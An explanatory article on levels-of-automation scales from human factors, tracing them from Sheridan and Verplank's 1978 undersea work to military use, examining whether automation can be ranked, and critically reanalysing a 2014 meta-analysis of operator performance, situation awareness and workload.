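# The dispute over levels-of-automation scales and their use to grade military autonomy

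## What levels-of-automation scales are and what they claim

Levels-of-automation scales are ranked lists that describe how a person and a machine divide a task. A typical scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, with levels in between such as a machine that suggests an action or one that acts unless somebody stops it. The scales belong to human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with equipment. They began with remote-controlled undersea vehicles, spread to cockpits and control rooms, and later entered military documents to state how much a system may do without its operator. Researchers have disagreed about them for more than twenty years, partly because different people have used the same short list for different purposes.

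### Where the ten levels came from

An older approach divided tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement, noticing faint sounds and lights) and what machines do better (answering control signals quickly, applying great force smoothly). A designer could then assign each task to whichever did it better. Human-factors researchers call this division of tasks "function allocation". In its simple form, it gives each task entirely to a person or a machine, which fits the idea that a system is either automated or not.

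In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, with their sensors and mechanical arms, from a distance. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became dangerous, and the remote arms were clumsy. No robot could yet do the whole job alone. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes Sheridan and Verplank's admission that nobody yet had such devices "or the understanding to build such devices".

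They proposed supervisory control, in which a person plans a stretch of work, instructs the computer, watches it run and steps in if something goes wrong. With an experimental arm at MIT in those years, the operator recorded a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, and the computer then gripped the nut, turned it and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the computer tried again. Once the nut came free, the operator got control back. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes this arrangement. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

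Most people cite a shortened version from a 2000 journal paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The left-hand column below follows its wording as reproduced in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019). The right-hand column condenses the 1978 levels as given in Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo's *Human control of AI systems* (2024).

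| Level | 2000 version | 1978 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no assistance: human must make all decisions and actions | Human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to implement |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives, or | Computer helps by determining the options |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few, or | Computer helps determine the options and suggests one, which the human may ignore |
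| 4 | suggests one alternative | Computer selects an action; human may or may not do it |
| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves, or | Computer selects an action and implements it if the human approves |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution, or | Computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | Computer does the whole job and tells the human what it did |
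| 8 | informs the human only if asked, or | Computer does the whole job and reports only on request |
| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | Computer does the whole job and decides what the human should be told |
| 10 | The computer decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | Computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human about it |

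What distinguishes one level from the next changes twice as the levels rise. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the machine offers the person. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the machine needs the person's approval to act or can act unless the person vetoes it. At levels 7 to 9 the machine has already acted, and the levels differ only in how it reports the action.

Most of the differences between the two columns are small. The suggestion of a single option is at level 3 in 1978 and level 4 in 2000. At level 1, the 1978 text has a computer carry out what the person decided, while the 2000 text has no computer help. The difference at level 6 is larger. In 1978 the person learns of the action in plenty of time to stop it, while in 2000 the person has a restricted time to veto it. This change hardly matters for an underwater arm, but for a weapon, "plenty of time" and "restricted time"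 could describe two quite different safeguards at the same numbered level.

The shortened list also left out the context of the original table. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, the 1978 table ran to three pages and had three columns, which described each level, what the human does, and what the computer does. It broke the work into small elements (requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, telling the other party about it), and arrows between the human and computer columns showed which element had to wait for which. Its title restricted it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step", so a level originally applied to one decision, not to a vehicle, let alone a mission. Johnson and colleagues think later writers applied the list well beyond that scope, and they quote Sheridan's remark that people had taken the level descriptions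 "more seriously than were expected".

### Four stages, each with its own level

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that a machine can take over four kinds of work, which human-factors researchers call stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. The stages follow a simple model of how a person handles a task, and each has its own level of automation. In a hospital, one machine might flag a patient's abnormal heart rhythm, another combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, another recommend a drug, and a pump deliver it. A doctor could accept a fully automatic diagnosis and then choose the treatment unaided, or make the diagnosis alone and let software propose a treatment.

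Describing a system therefore takes a profile of four ratings, one for each stage, instead of a single number. In the 2000 paper, the ten-level list applies only to the selection of decisions and actions. Its wording makes little sense for the other stages, which have only a rougher scale from low to high. A radar that sweeps the sky, for example, does not "suggest one alternative". Some researchers later combined levels and stages into a single ranking called the degree of automation.

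Take an invented air-defence battery with a radar, a control station and several launchers.

| Stage | What happens in the battery | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar searches the sky and tracks what it finds; the crew only chooses the sector | High |
| Analysing it | Software labels each track as friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft or missile, from its speed, its path and its reply to a radio query; the crew can change a label | Fairly high |
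| Selecting an action | Software picks a track to engage and a launcher; nothing fires until the crew approves | Level 5 |
| Carrying it out | The launcher fires and the missile steers itself; the crew can order it to self-destruct | High |

Now suppose the crew expects a large attack and switches to a mode in which the battery fires unless somebody vetoes within ten seconds. Selection goes from level 5 to level 6, and the rest of the table stays the same. But if a distracted or overloaded operator does nothing, the battery now fires, whereas at level 5 it would have held fire.

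Unlike the phrase "level 5" alone, the profile also shows that software has already labelled a track hostile before the crew approves a shot at it. Whether anyone has time to check that label is a separate matter. Because a level applies only to a single step, a battery can't be graded until someone specifies which decision they mean. The crew's decision to enter the veto mode, for example, was level 1 because they made it with no help from the computer.

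### What the scales are supposed to affect

Most experiments on levels of automation measure how well the task gets done and the state of the person doing it. Researchers mainly use three terms to describe that state.

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. An operator in the battery has it if she knows that six tracks are on the screen, that one is a friendly aircraft coming home, and that it will cross the engagement zone in about a minute. Researchers commonly measure it by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the displays and asking the operator what was on them.

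Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and effort a task takes up. Experimenters measure it by asking people to rate it, or by adding a second task and seeing how much performance on that task drops.

A person is out of the loop when they have stopped following a task that a machine performs and are slow to step in. Tsamados and colleagues also count a person who notices the problem but cannot respond properly. They give the example of the loss of Air France flight 447 from Rio to Paris, in which the crew could neither work out what had failed nor manage without it.

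In the usual account, the machine takes over some of the work, so the operator's workload drops and their attention moves to other tasks or wanders. Their situation awareness declines because nothing requires them to keep it current. These effects stay hidden until the machine meets something it cannot handle and the operator has to take over unprepared. Over months, the operator's skills also decline from disuse.

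The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that has shot at friendly aircraft, seems to be an example of this. Tsamados and colleagues report that the US Army, after an investigation, admitted that Patriot operators "commonly lose situational awareness of air tracks". But the Army also admitted that training standards were missing and that the procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. The case is consistent with the account, but it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the level of automation and how much from the Army's failure to train crews to work with it.

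A middle level of automation might suit people best if full automation puts them out of the loop and manual work exhausts them. Gawron traces the worry about both extremes to the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who in 1987 associated manual work with high workload and fatigue, and full automation with boredom, complacency and fading competence. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris built a five-level scale in 1995 to study the problem. It starts with no automation, followed by "decision support" (the system suggests, the person decides and acts), "consensual AI" (the system decides and acts with the person's agreement), "monitored AI" (the person can only veto) and full automation. The three middle levels correspond roughly to levels 4, 5 and 6 of the longer list.

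Endsley and David Kaber then produced a larger scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Like Sheridan's, it has ten levels, but each level is defined by assigning four jobs to the human, the computer or both: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At the level called decision support, for instance, both generate options, the human selects one and the computer implements it. Endsley and Kaber designed the scale for experiments, to find out whether intermediate levels would keep operators involved enough to preserve their situation awareness, and they tested the levels on people controlling a changing task.

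The same number can mean different things on these two well-known ten-level scales. The number of levels also varies. A later version of Sheridan's list has eight, and Gawron mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours.

### Five claims in one list

Someone who uses a scale may be relying on any of several claims about it, often without saying which.

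- Systems can be ranked. Given two systems that do the same job, it is possible to say which is the more automated.
- Rank predicts performance. Knowing the level tells a researcher something about how well person and machine do together while the automation works, and how well the person copes once it has failed.
- The division on the scale is how the work is done. If the scale has the machine selecting and the person approving, an observer in the control room would see roughly that, and would not find the operator busy with a good deal of checking, coaxing and working around that appears nowhere on the list.
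- The scale helps designers choose. A team deciding how much to automate will choose better with the scale than without it.
- The level shows who holds authority. This one hides an ambiguity. Nominal authority is the power to decide that rules or a system description assign to a person or machine. Effective authority is the power to decide that they have in practice, given time, information and workload. A ten-second veto gives an operator the nominal kind, and may or may not give her the effective kind.

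Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Ranking aircraft by their number of windows gives a sound order that predicts very little. Insurers predict accidents from postcodes without describing how anyone drives, and a scale could likewise, in principle, predict performance while misdescribing the work. An accurate description may not help a designer choose which level to build. A level might correctly record whose approval the rules require before a missile is launched, even if it predicts nothing about performance. The closest to an exception is that predicting performance from rank requires a ranking, but it only has to order the systems being compared, so a researcher does not need a universal scale.

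Critics dispute different claims. According to the survey by Tsamados and colleagues, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett question whether the levels have been empirically validated and whether they are very useful, which concerns prediction and design. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues doubt that people and machines can simply replace one another, which is an objection to the scale as a description of the work. Kaber, who helped build one of the scales, objects that Sheridan and Verplank's levels omit moral responsibility and do not address levels that change during an operation. These objections relate most directly to authority.

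*Modeling Human–System Interaction* defends the levels against the complaint that they gave designers no guidance by pointing out that the original 1978 report was never meant to provide any. That is a fair defence of the report, but it doesn't help an engineer or an army that has since adopted the levels as guidance, and it leaves open whether a system's rank on the scale predicts performance.

The main exchanges, by date:

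- 2002: Sidney Dekker and David Woods
- 2008: Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens
- 2012: the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon
- 2014: a meta-analysis of 18 experiments
- 2018: Kaber, and several replies to him
- 2020: Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning; Wickens and colleagues
- 2024: Skraaning and Jamieson; Tsamados and colleagues

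## Whether systems can be ranked from less to more automated

Ranking two systems means measuring them, at least roughly, so it matters what kind of measurement a level is. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into types, three of which are useful here.

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a short note on Stevens's classification of scales, gives the example of mineral hardness, where a mineral ranks above any other it can scratch. On the usual ten-point scale, corundum is at 9 and diamond at 10, but diamond is several times as hard, a much larger gap than the one between the minerals at 8 and 9. An interval scale has equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the Celsius zero is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale,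 such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so one rope can be twice as long as another.

Statisticians have argued about this scheme ever since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its use in designing statistical software. Whoever is right about that, a number that records only the order of automation levels doesn't measure the size of the steps between them.

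The ten levels are ordinal at best. Nobody has shown that going from level 2 to level 3 adds as much automation as going from 5 to 6, and a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4. So saying that an upgrade raised a system "by two levels" means little, and so does averaging a system's ratings for the four stages into a single figure.

### Several meanings of "more"

No single test ranks the ten levels of automation the way scratching ranks minerals by hardness. The lower levels differ in the options the computer offers, the middle levels in whether it needs human consent, and the highest levels in what it reports to the human.

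In a real system, the options offered, the operator's control and the reporting can vary separately. The machine may offer every option, a few or one. It may need consent, allow a veto or allow neither. It may report always, on request or at its own discretion. Some of the 27 combinations make little sense (a computer that will act regardless has little reason to offer a menu), but many do, and the scale includes only a few. For example, an air-defence program might show the crew three possible shots and take the first unless they pick another within ten seconds. It belongs at level 3 by the number of options and at level 6 by the veto. Most people would probably call it level 6 because the veto seems to matter more, which is a sensible judgement but not one that the scale provides.

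The top of the list has a different problem. If an engineer switches off a routine status message, so that operators have to ask for it, the system moves from level 7 to level 8 even though it does the same work as before. It is more automated only if "more automated" means "less closely supervised".

Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, tried to separate these meanings in a 2005 paper for the US Air Force. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* treats automation as delegation to a subordinate and distinguishes three ways a boss can delegate more. Miller's example is an assistant who books travel.

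- The task can be broader. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" leaves the assistant more to decide than an instruction to use a particular website and look for a non-stop flight.
- The assistant can have more authority over the task, and hand over finished tickets where another assistant would need approval for each booking.
- The assistant can control more resources, such as $5,000 of company credit instead of $100.

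In Miller's view, Sheridan's list mostly describes the second of these. It covers how much approval and reporting the person requires, but contains little about what the machine is doing or how much equipment it controls.

Authority can also differ between the parts of one job. Miller gives the example of a mission in which a drone flies over a target and photographs it. The software might need approval for its plan to get an aircraft airborne, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the pictures, so no single level describes the whole mission. A commander could still set the software's authority over one part of the mission by policy, and Miller mentions a standing rule that a human operator must always approve the release of weapons.

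Miller counts a system as more automated if it rises on any of the three dimensions. This works when the other two stay the same, but his scheme cannot rank two systems when each is higher on a different dimension. For example, a program that flies one drone through a whole mission without asking for approval has more authority than one that directs thirty drones but needs approval for every move, while the second has more resources.

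### The three postulates behind degree of automation

Some researchers wanted a single ranking anyway, because they wanted to compare experiments. In 2014 a team that included Wickens pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. Each experiment had people work with two or more kinds of automation, and the team had to put these in order. They called the ordering the degree of automation and based it on three postulates, each of which applies when everything else is equal:

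1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

The team wrote that the ranking is meaningful only if the reader accepts these assumptions. They added that researchers in the field already seemed to make the same assumptions when they wrote of "more automation".

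Few people would dispute the ranking of systems when each one keeps all the automation of the one before and adds more. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots under conditions that fit this pattern. The pilots always tracked and monitored by hand, but the help they got with targeting varied. In one condition they had none. In another, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot kept control of weapon release. In a third, the computer also released the weapon. A higher rank does not necessarily mean better performance, though. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation than with full.

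The second postulate is the easiest to doubt. If a gunner aims and fires a motor-driven turret by eye, the turret automates only the last stage, carrying out an action. A radar that labels every aircraft in the sky and leaves the rest to the crew automates an earlier stage. Read literally, the postulate ranks the turret as more automated than the radar, which seems wrong. The team answers that automation of a later stage typically comes on top of automation at the earlier stages. Where that is true, "later" is a fair shorthand for "more", but it isn't true of the turret.

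The ranks can also be compared only within a single study. For each study, the team ranked manual work 0 and numbered the automated conditions upwards from 1. One member assigned the ranks and two others checked them. Conditions ranked 2 in a cockpit study and in a chemical plant study may have nothing in common except that each was judged more automated than the condition ranked 1 in its own study.

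### Two drones with no order between them

The team described another case, in which one system automates an earlier stage at a higher level and the other automates a later stage at a lower level. Two hypothetical surveillance drones fit this description. The team said their postulates could not settle which of two such systems is more automated.

| Stage | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A camera sweeps an area that the operator chose | The same |
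| Analysing it | Software labels every vehicle it sees, with no help from the operator (high) | The operator studies the video and labels the vehicles (manual) |
| Selecting an action | The operator decides unaided whether to follow, report or attack (manual) | Software proposes one of these, and the operator may ignore it (low) |
| Carrying it out | The drone flies itself to the point the operator gives it | The same |

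Drone A is more automated under the first postulate because it has the higher level of automation, but Drone B is more automated under the second because its automation is at the later stage.

Assigning numbers to the levels doesn't settle which drone is more automated, because the result depends entirely on how much a point at one stage is worth relative to a point at another, which no scale specifies. Suppose manual counts as 0, low as 1 and high as 2, and each point of analysis is worth one unit. Drone A then scores 2 units. Drone B has one point of action selection. If that point is worth one unit, A is more automated; if it is worth three, B is; and if it is worth two, they tie. The scores of 0, 1 and 2 are also arbitrary, since nobody knows that "high" is twice "low".

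Ranking these drones would require interval or ratio scales for both levels and stages. The 2014 team had no confidence that anyone had built such scales or could build them. The problem did not affect their analysis, because none of the 18 experiments contained a comparison of this kind. An army choosing between drones from two manufacturers may face it, because the manufacturers did not design their products to differ in only one respect.

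Testing may not need the ranking either. For Drone A, a tester would want to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. For Drone B, they would want to know how often the software proposes an attack when it should propose following, and how readily operators accept these proposals. The two profiles show that these are the questions to test, and ranking one drone as "more automated" would not answer them.

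### What disappears when a continuum becomes a list

The drones at least have clear profiles, but Miller goes further in his 2018 reply to Kaber and doubts that the cases within each box of such a profile are uniform. He argues that relations between people and automation vary continuously and in many respects at once. A scheme of levels divides this variation into blocks and treats everything within a block as alike.

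Miller's counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter. It may delete a known scam without notifying the user, move a doubtful advertisement to a spam folder, and put a warning on a message from an unfamiliar sender. The deletion looks like level 9 or 10. The spam folder is closer to level 8, since the user finds out by looking. The warning is only analysis and leaves the action to the user. One level for the whole filter would misdescribe most of what it does. Miller thinks that assigning a level to each stage of each component would have the same problem, which makes his objection harder to answer than one aimed only at the original ten-level list.

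Miller thinks dividing a continuum into steps is useful when it removes confusing detail and keeps the relationships that explain what happens. Cancer staging, for example, ignores most of what is particular about a tumour, which is acceptable because doctors know which features predict survival. Miller argues that researchers do not yet know enough about people and automation to tell which details they can drop. They need better models first and could then build a sound set of levels from those.

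Regulators have a more immediate worry about lost detail. Kaliardos (2022) wrote *Enough Fluff* from inside the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs in the United States. A manufacturer may have to account for hundreds of functions and subfunctions, and specialists examine what each one does, how it is implemented, what it assumes about the crew and how it interacts with the rest. According to Kaliardos, these specialists don't use categories of automation, because the categories hide the details they need to check. He sees a similar problem in operations, where airlines have had to revise policies based on levels of automation.

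Kaliardos uses cars to show how much a short list of levels can leave out. SAE, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. He starts with three driving functions: controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode for when something goes wrong, which makes six. Each of those may or may not include judging whether conditions such as weather suit the function, which makes 12. Separating decisions from actions makes 24. If each of the 24 could go to either the driver or the car, there would be more than 16 million ways to divide the driving. Most would be absurd, but six levels still capture very few of the possibilities. At level 1, for example, the car controls either speed or steering, and the level doesn't specify which.

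SAE seems to have had doubts about the numbering. The blog post *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* reports that the second version of the standard warned readers not to take the numbers as an ordering. Its writer had lobbied for the change but thought it did not go far enough. Kaliardos is less critical. He accepts that the levels suit their stated purpose of description, but objects to using such categories to set requirements. He cites an advisory committee on long-range drone flights that appeared to recommend tying pilots' qualifications and aircraft equipment to a similar coarse scale.

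A single scale from manual to automatic also implies that a person loses whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that assumption and urges designers to aim for both high human control and high automation. A camera drone that steadies itself in the wind, for example, gives its pilot more control over the picture because the pilot can concentrate on the shot. A defender of levels could reasonably reply that steadying the drone and choosing the shot are separate functions, each with its own level, but this reply gives up on assigning the drone a single level.

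### How much an order can do

Defenders of the ranking claim less for it than the critics suppose. Wickens also replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying the degree-of-automation model in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet part of Kaber's concern about its use in design. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises the elaboration as a need to account for sudden jumps in how people respond as automation increases. Such jumps would be awkward for a scale with equal steps, but an ordinal scale can accommodate them because its steps can differ in size. This includes the large jump that the pooled experiments suggest occurs when machines begin to select actions.

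A team comparing versions of one system often needs only to rank them. Suppose engineers have three versions of a cockpit aid: one highlights a fault, one also diagnoses it, and one also proposes a remedy. They can test whether pilots cope worse after a failure with each step from the first version to the third, without knowing how much more automated the third is than the second. Even some critics accept this limited use of levels. In Kaber's summary, the engineer Mary Cummings denies that levels have any use in design beyond classifying systems, and Endsley keeps them as one variable in a wider model.

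This also weakens Miller's demand that models come before levels. Experimenters learn about automation by comparing a few versions of it, and they must choose those versions beforehand. A provisional ranking lets them choose, and they can drop it if the results show no pattern. Miller's argument is much stronger against someone who has no experiment in mind and wants a number to put in a regulation.

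Rating each stage separately also recovers much of the lost information. It distinguishes the two drones, which a single number would confuse. Stages are too coarse for the e-mail filter, which needs a rating for each decision, so that deleting scams is rated separately from the warnings. Miller's earlier paper is consistent with this approach, since it treats the four stages as rough groupings of more specific tasks. But finer ratings make the description longer. Rating an aircraft function by function produces hundreds of entries, and a description that long resembles the approval file that Kaliardos prefers to levels.

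Two arrangements can be ranked when they do the same job and one is at least as automated as the other in every respect that matters, and more so in at least one. The pilots' targeting aids meet this condition, as do the two modes of the air-defence battery described earlier, which differ only in whether the crew must approve a shot or may only veto it. Two arrangements cannot be ranked if one is more automated in analysis and the other in selection, or if one has more authority and the other more weapons. Systems that do different jobs cannot be ranked either. A missile battery and a hospital drug pump may both be at level 5, but this means only that each waits for somebody's approval.

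A rank applies to a mode, so a system that changes modes can have more than one rank. Suppose two batteries fire only if the crew consents, but one has a switch that lets it fire unless the crew vetoes it. The two are equally automated until someone turns the switch. Anyone who grades them has to say whether the grade is for the current mode or the one the switch enables.

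## What the pooled experiments found

Several experiments in the 1990s gave conflicting results on whether a system's rank on a levels-of-automation scale predicts how well people perform with it. They compared people's performance with different versions of the same automation, both while it worked and after it stopped.

### Two early experiments that disagreed

Endsley and Kiris tested their five-level scale in 1995 on a navigation task. People made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that works out recommendations from stored rules, and then had to decide without it when it failed. Those who had relied on it took longer to decide, and their slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. This loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed it to a shift from active to passive work, arguing that people take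 in less when they only watch a decision being made. Later researchers cited the experiment as evidence for middle levels of automation.

Endsley and Kaber then tested all ten levels of their longer scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for those that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation cut out at three random moments for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters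 froze the screen three times and asked the student about the boxes.

Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the planning and choosing and the computer only helped carry out the choice. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer drew up the options together. Whether the student or the computer made the final choice hardly mattered. But the fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8, and the most did so under manual control.

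After a failure, the students did worst if they had been working at level 3 or level 8. These levels are far apart on the scale, but both let students queue boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on boxes further down the queue and so paid too little attention to what was happening at that moment, including the failure.

The result for situation awareness was the reverse of the one from 1995. Students understood the state of the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made the choice or shared in it, than at the other levels, including manual control. The difference was reliable only for questions about what the situation meant, not for questions about what was on the screen or what would happen next. Kaber and Endsley attributed the difference to students having too little time to look at the boxes when they had to choose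 as well as monitor and plan.

Both results could be right, because the effect of handing over a decision may depend on how busy the person is. It may free an overloaded person to look around, but give someone with time to spare less reason to look. If so, the level of automation alone would not predict situation awareness.

### How the 2014 team combined 18 experiments

The 2014 meta-analysis tested the "lumberjack effect", the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it more when the automation fails. Its authors took the name from a saying about trees, "the taller they are, the farther they fall". They also expected workload and situation awareness to decrease as the degree of automation rose.

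The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. An experiment qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant outcome. They found 18 such experiments and used the postulates described earlier to rank the conditions within each.

The experiments measured different things, such as the time to find a fault, the accuracy of a decision, or how long a pressure stayed outside its limits. To combine them, the team sorted the measures into broad outcomes. Routine performance was how well person and machine did together while the automation worked, and return-to-manual performance was how well the person did after it had broken down completely. Situation awareness was the loosest category. It included answers to questions asked while a simulation was paused, but also errors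 such as following wrong advice, which the team took as a sign that the person had not understood the situation. People may follow wrong advice for other reasons, so a drop in this category does not always mean that they knew less.

Meta-analyses usually average the size of each study's effect. Few of the 18 papers reported effect sizes, so the team used statistical significance to rank the outcomes. The better of two conditions got the higher rank if the difference was significant, and otherwise they tied. A large difference therefore counts no more than a small one, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as a tie.

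For each study and outcome, the team then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. It compares the conditions two at a time. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also did better, and disagrees if it did worse. The values in the team's table match the version of the formula that corrects for ties:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on outcome)

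Suppose an experiment has three aids, and only the most automated one does significantly better than the others. Of the three pairs, two agree, because the more automated aid does better, and the third is a tie. All three pairs differ in automation but only two differ in outcome, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or .816. This value, positive or negative, appears several times in the table.

Tau would also be .816 if the least automated aid did worse than the other two and those two tied. It therefore shows that performance rose between the lowest and highest levels of automation, but not at which step.

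In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of plus or minus 1, the strongest possible value, however small the difference is. Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which tested ten levels, gave a tau of .637 for routine performance. The team averaged the taus without weighting them, so a comparison of two aids could count for more than an experiment with ten levels.

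Finally, the team used a t test to check whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | .29 | .042 |

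The best supported result is that more automation improves performance while the automation works. Routine performance rose with the degree of automation in 12 of the 16 studies, showed no relation to it in three and fell in one. This is roughly to be expected, since few people would build or test an aid they thought would make performance worse.

The harm to performance after a failure is smaller and less consistent. Five of the nine studies found that return-to-manual performance fell as the degree of automation rose, and the rest found no relation or a weak one in the other direction. The nine include the two early experiments. Endsley and Kiris's has a tau of −.837, a strong effect. Endsley and Kaber's has a tau of .025, practically zero, because students did badly after one low level and one high level. Automation affected recovery in that experiment, but the effect did not follow the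 ranking of levels.

The effect on situation awareness was borderline. Of the 11 studies that measured it, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that people were better informed. The team advised caution about this result because there were so few studies.

The published p-value makes the workload result look stronger than it is. The table gives a t value of −1.284 and a threshold of −1.363, which for 12 studies corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of .10. The t value falls short of that threshold, so the true p-value is higher, at about .11.

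There may also be a mistake in the other direction. The team lists Endsley and Kaber's experiment as finding much higher reported workload at higher degrees of automation, with a tau of .804. But the summary of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload when the computer chose the option, which it did mostly at the higher levels. The sign may have been reversed. If so, the average would be about −.38, a clearer drop in workload. Either way, the average is too uncertain to support much of the argument.

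### A boundary that rests on two studies

The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine starts choosing actions for them. They separated automation that helps a person understand a situation (acquiring and analysing information) from automation that helps them act on it (selecting an action and carrying it out). Six of the 18 experiments compared both kinds. In those six, the published average for routine performance rose from .51 to .68, and the average for return-to-manual performance fell from −.34 to −.90.

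They offered a plausible reason. People remember better what they produce themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who chooses each action may therefore keep a better picture of the system, which they need when the automation stops.

A figure of −.90 is close to the strongest correlation possible, and a designer might reasonably treat it as a warning never to cross the line. But only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance. The team does not draw attention to this, though it follows from their table. One is Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with −.816. The other is Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, with −1. Their average is about −.91, near enough to the published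 figure. (The six values for routine performance average .74, not .68, a discrepancy that makes no difference to the argument.)

The same three researchers ran both experiments that support the boundary, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. This isn't improper, but two related studies are much weaker evidence than six independent ones. The two experiments also contribute a good deal to the overall result. The other seven studies average about −.17 for return-to-manual performance, which the same t test can't reliably distinguish from zero.

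The 2012 experiment does not place the drop at the boundary either. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. It ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the oxygen and pressure within limits until it was complete. One group always worked by hand. The other three each had a different aid:

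- The first aid diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The second also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out.
- The third diagnosed the fault, listed the actions and carried them out itself once the student had confirmed them.

The students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three groups used their aids in the middle three. Comparing the first block with the last shows how using the aid affected a person's unaided performance.

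While the aids worked, students using any of them diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent in the manual group. They also found faults faster, averaging about 21 seconds with the third aid and about 28 with either of the other two. The third aid also produced the best control of the oxygen level. Manzey and colleagues point out that this was to be expected, because it was the only aid that did any of the controlling.

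When the students returned to manual work, the groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly. On average, they diagnosed faults faster than at the start, probably because of practice. The groups differed only in how long the oxygen stayed outside its limits. On this measure, students who had used either of the first two aids had improved since the first block, while those who had used the third had got slightly worse. The difference was weak, and it was significant only when the researchers combined the first two groups and compared them with the third.

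The claimed boundary lies between the first aid, which only diagnosed, and the second, which also selected actions. The decline appeared one step later, when the aid also carried out the actions. In the meta-analysis, this result became a tau of −.816, the value tau takes when one of three conditions differs from the other two, regardless of which step made the difference. The generation effect isn't needed to explain the decline, because students whose aid had operated the controls for two hours were out of practice at operating them.

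The evidence on situation awareness also fits the proposed explanation poorly. The meta-analysis lists the sleep-loss study as showing no effect of the degree of automation on situation awareness. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, students understood the task better when the computer took part in the choice. The boundary may be real for some tasks, but the pooled data do not establish it.

### Wrong advice is a different kind of failure

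Return-to-manual performance concerns automation that has plainly stopped. Automation can also keep running but be wrong, which may be harder to deal with because nothing prompts the person to take over. The 2012 experiment also tested this, by having the aids give a wrong diagnosis late in the fourth block, after a long run of correct ones.

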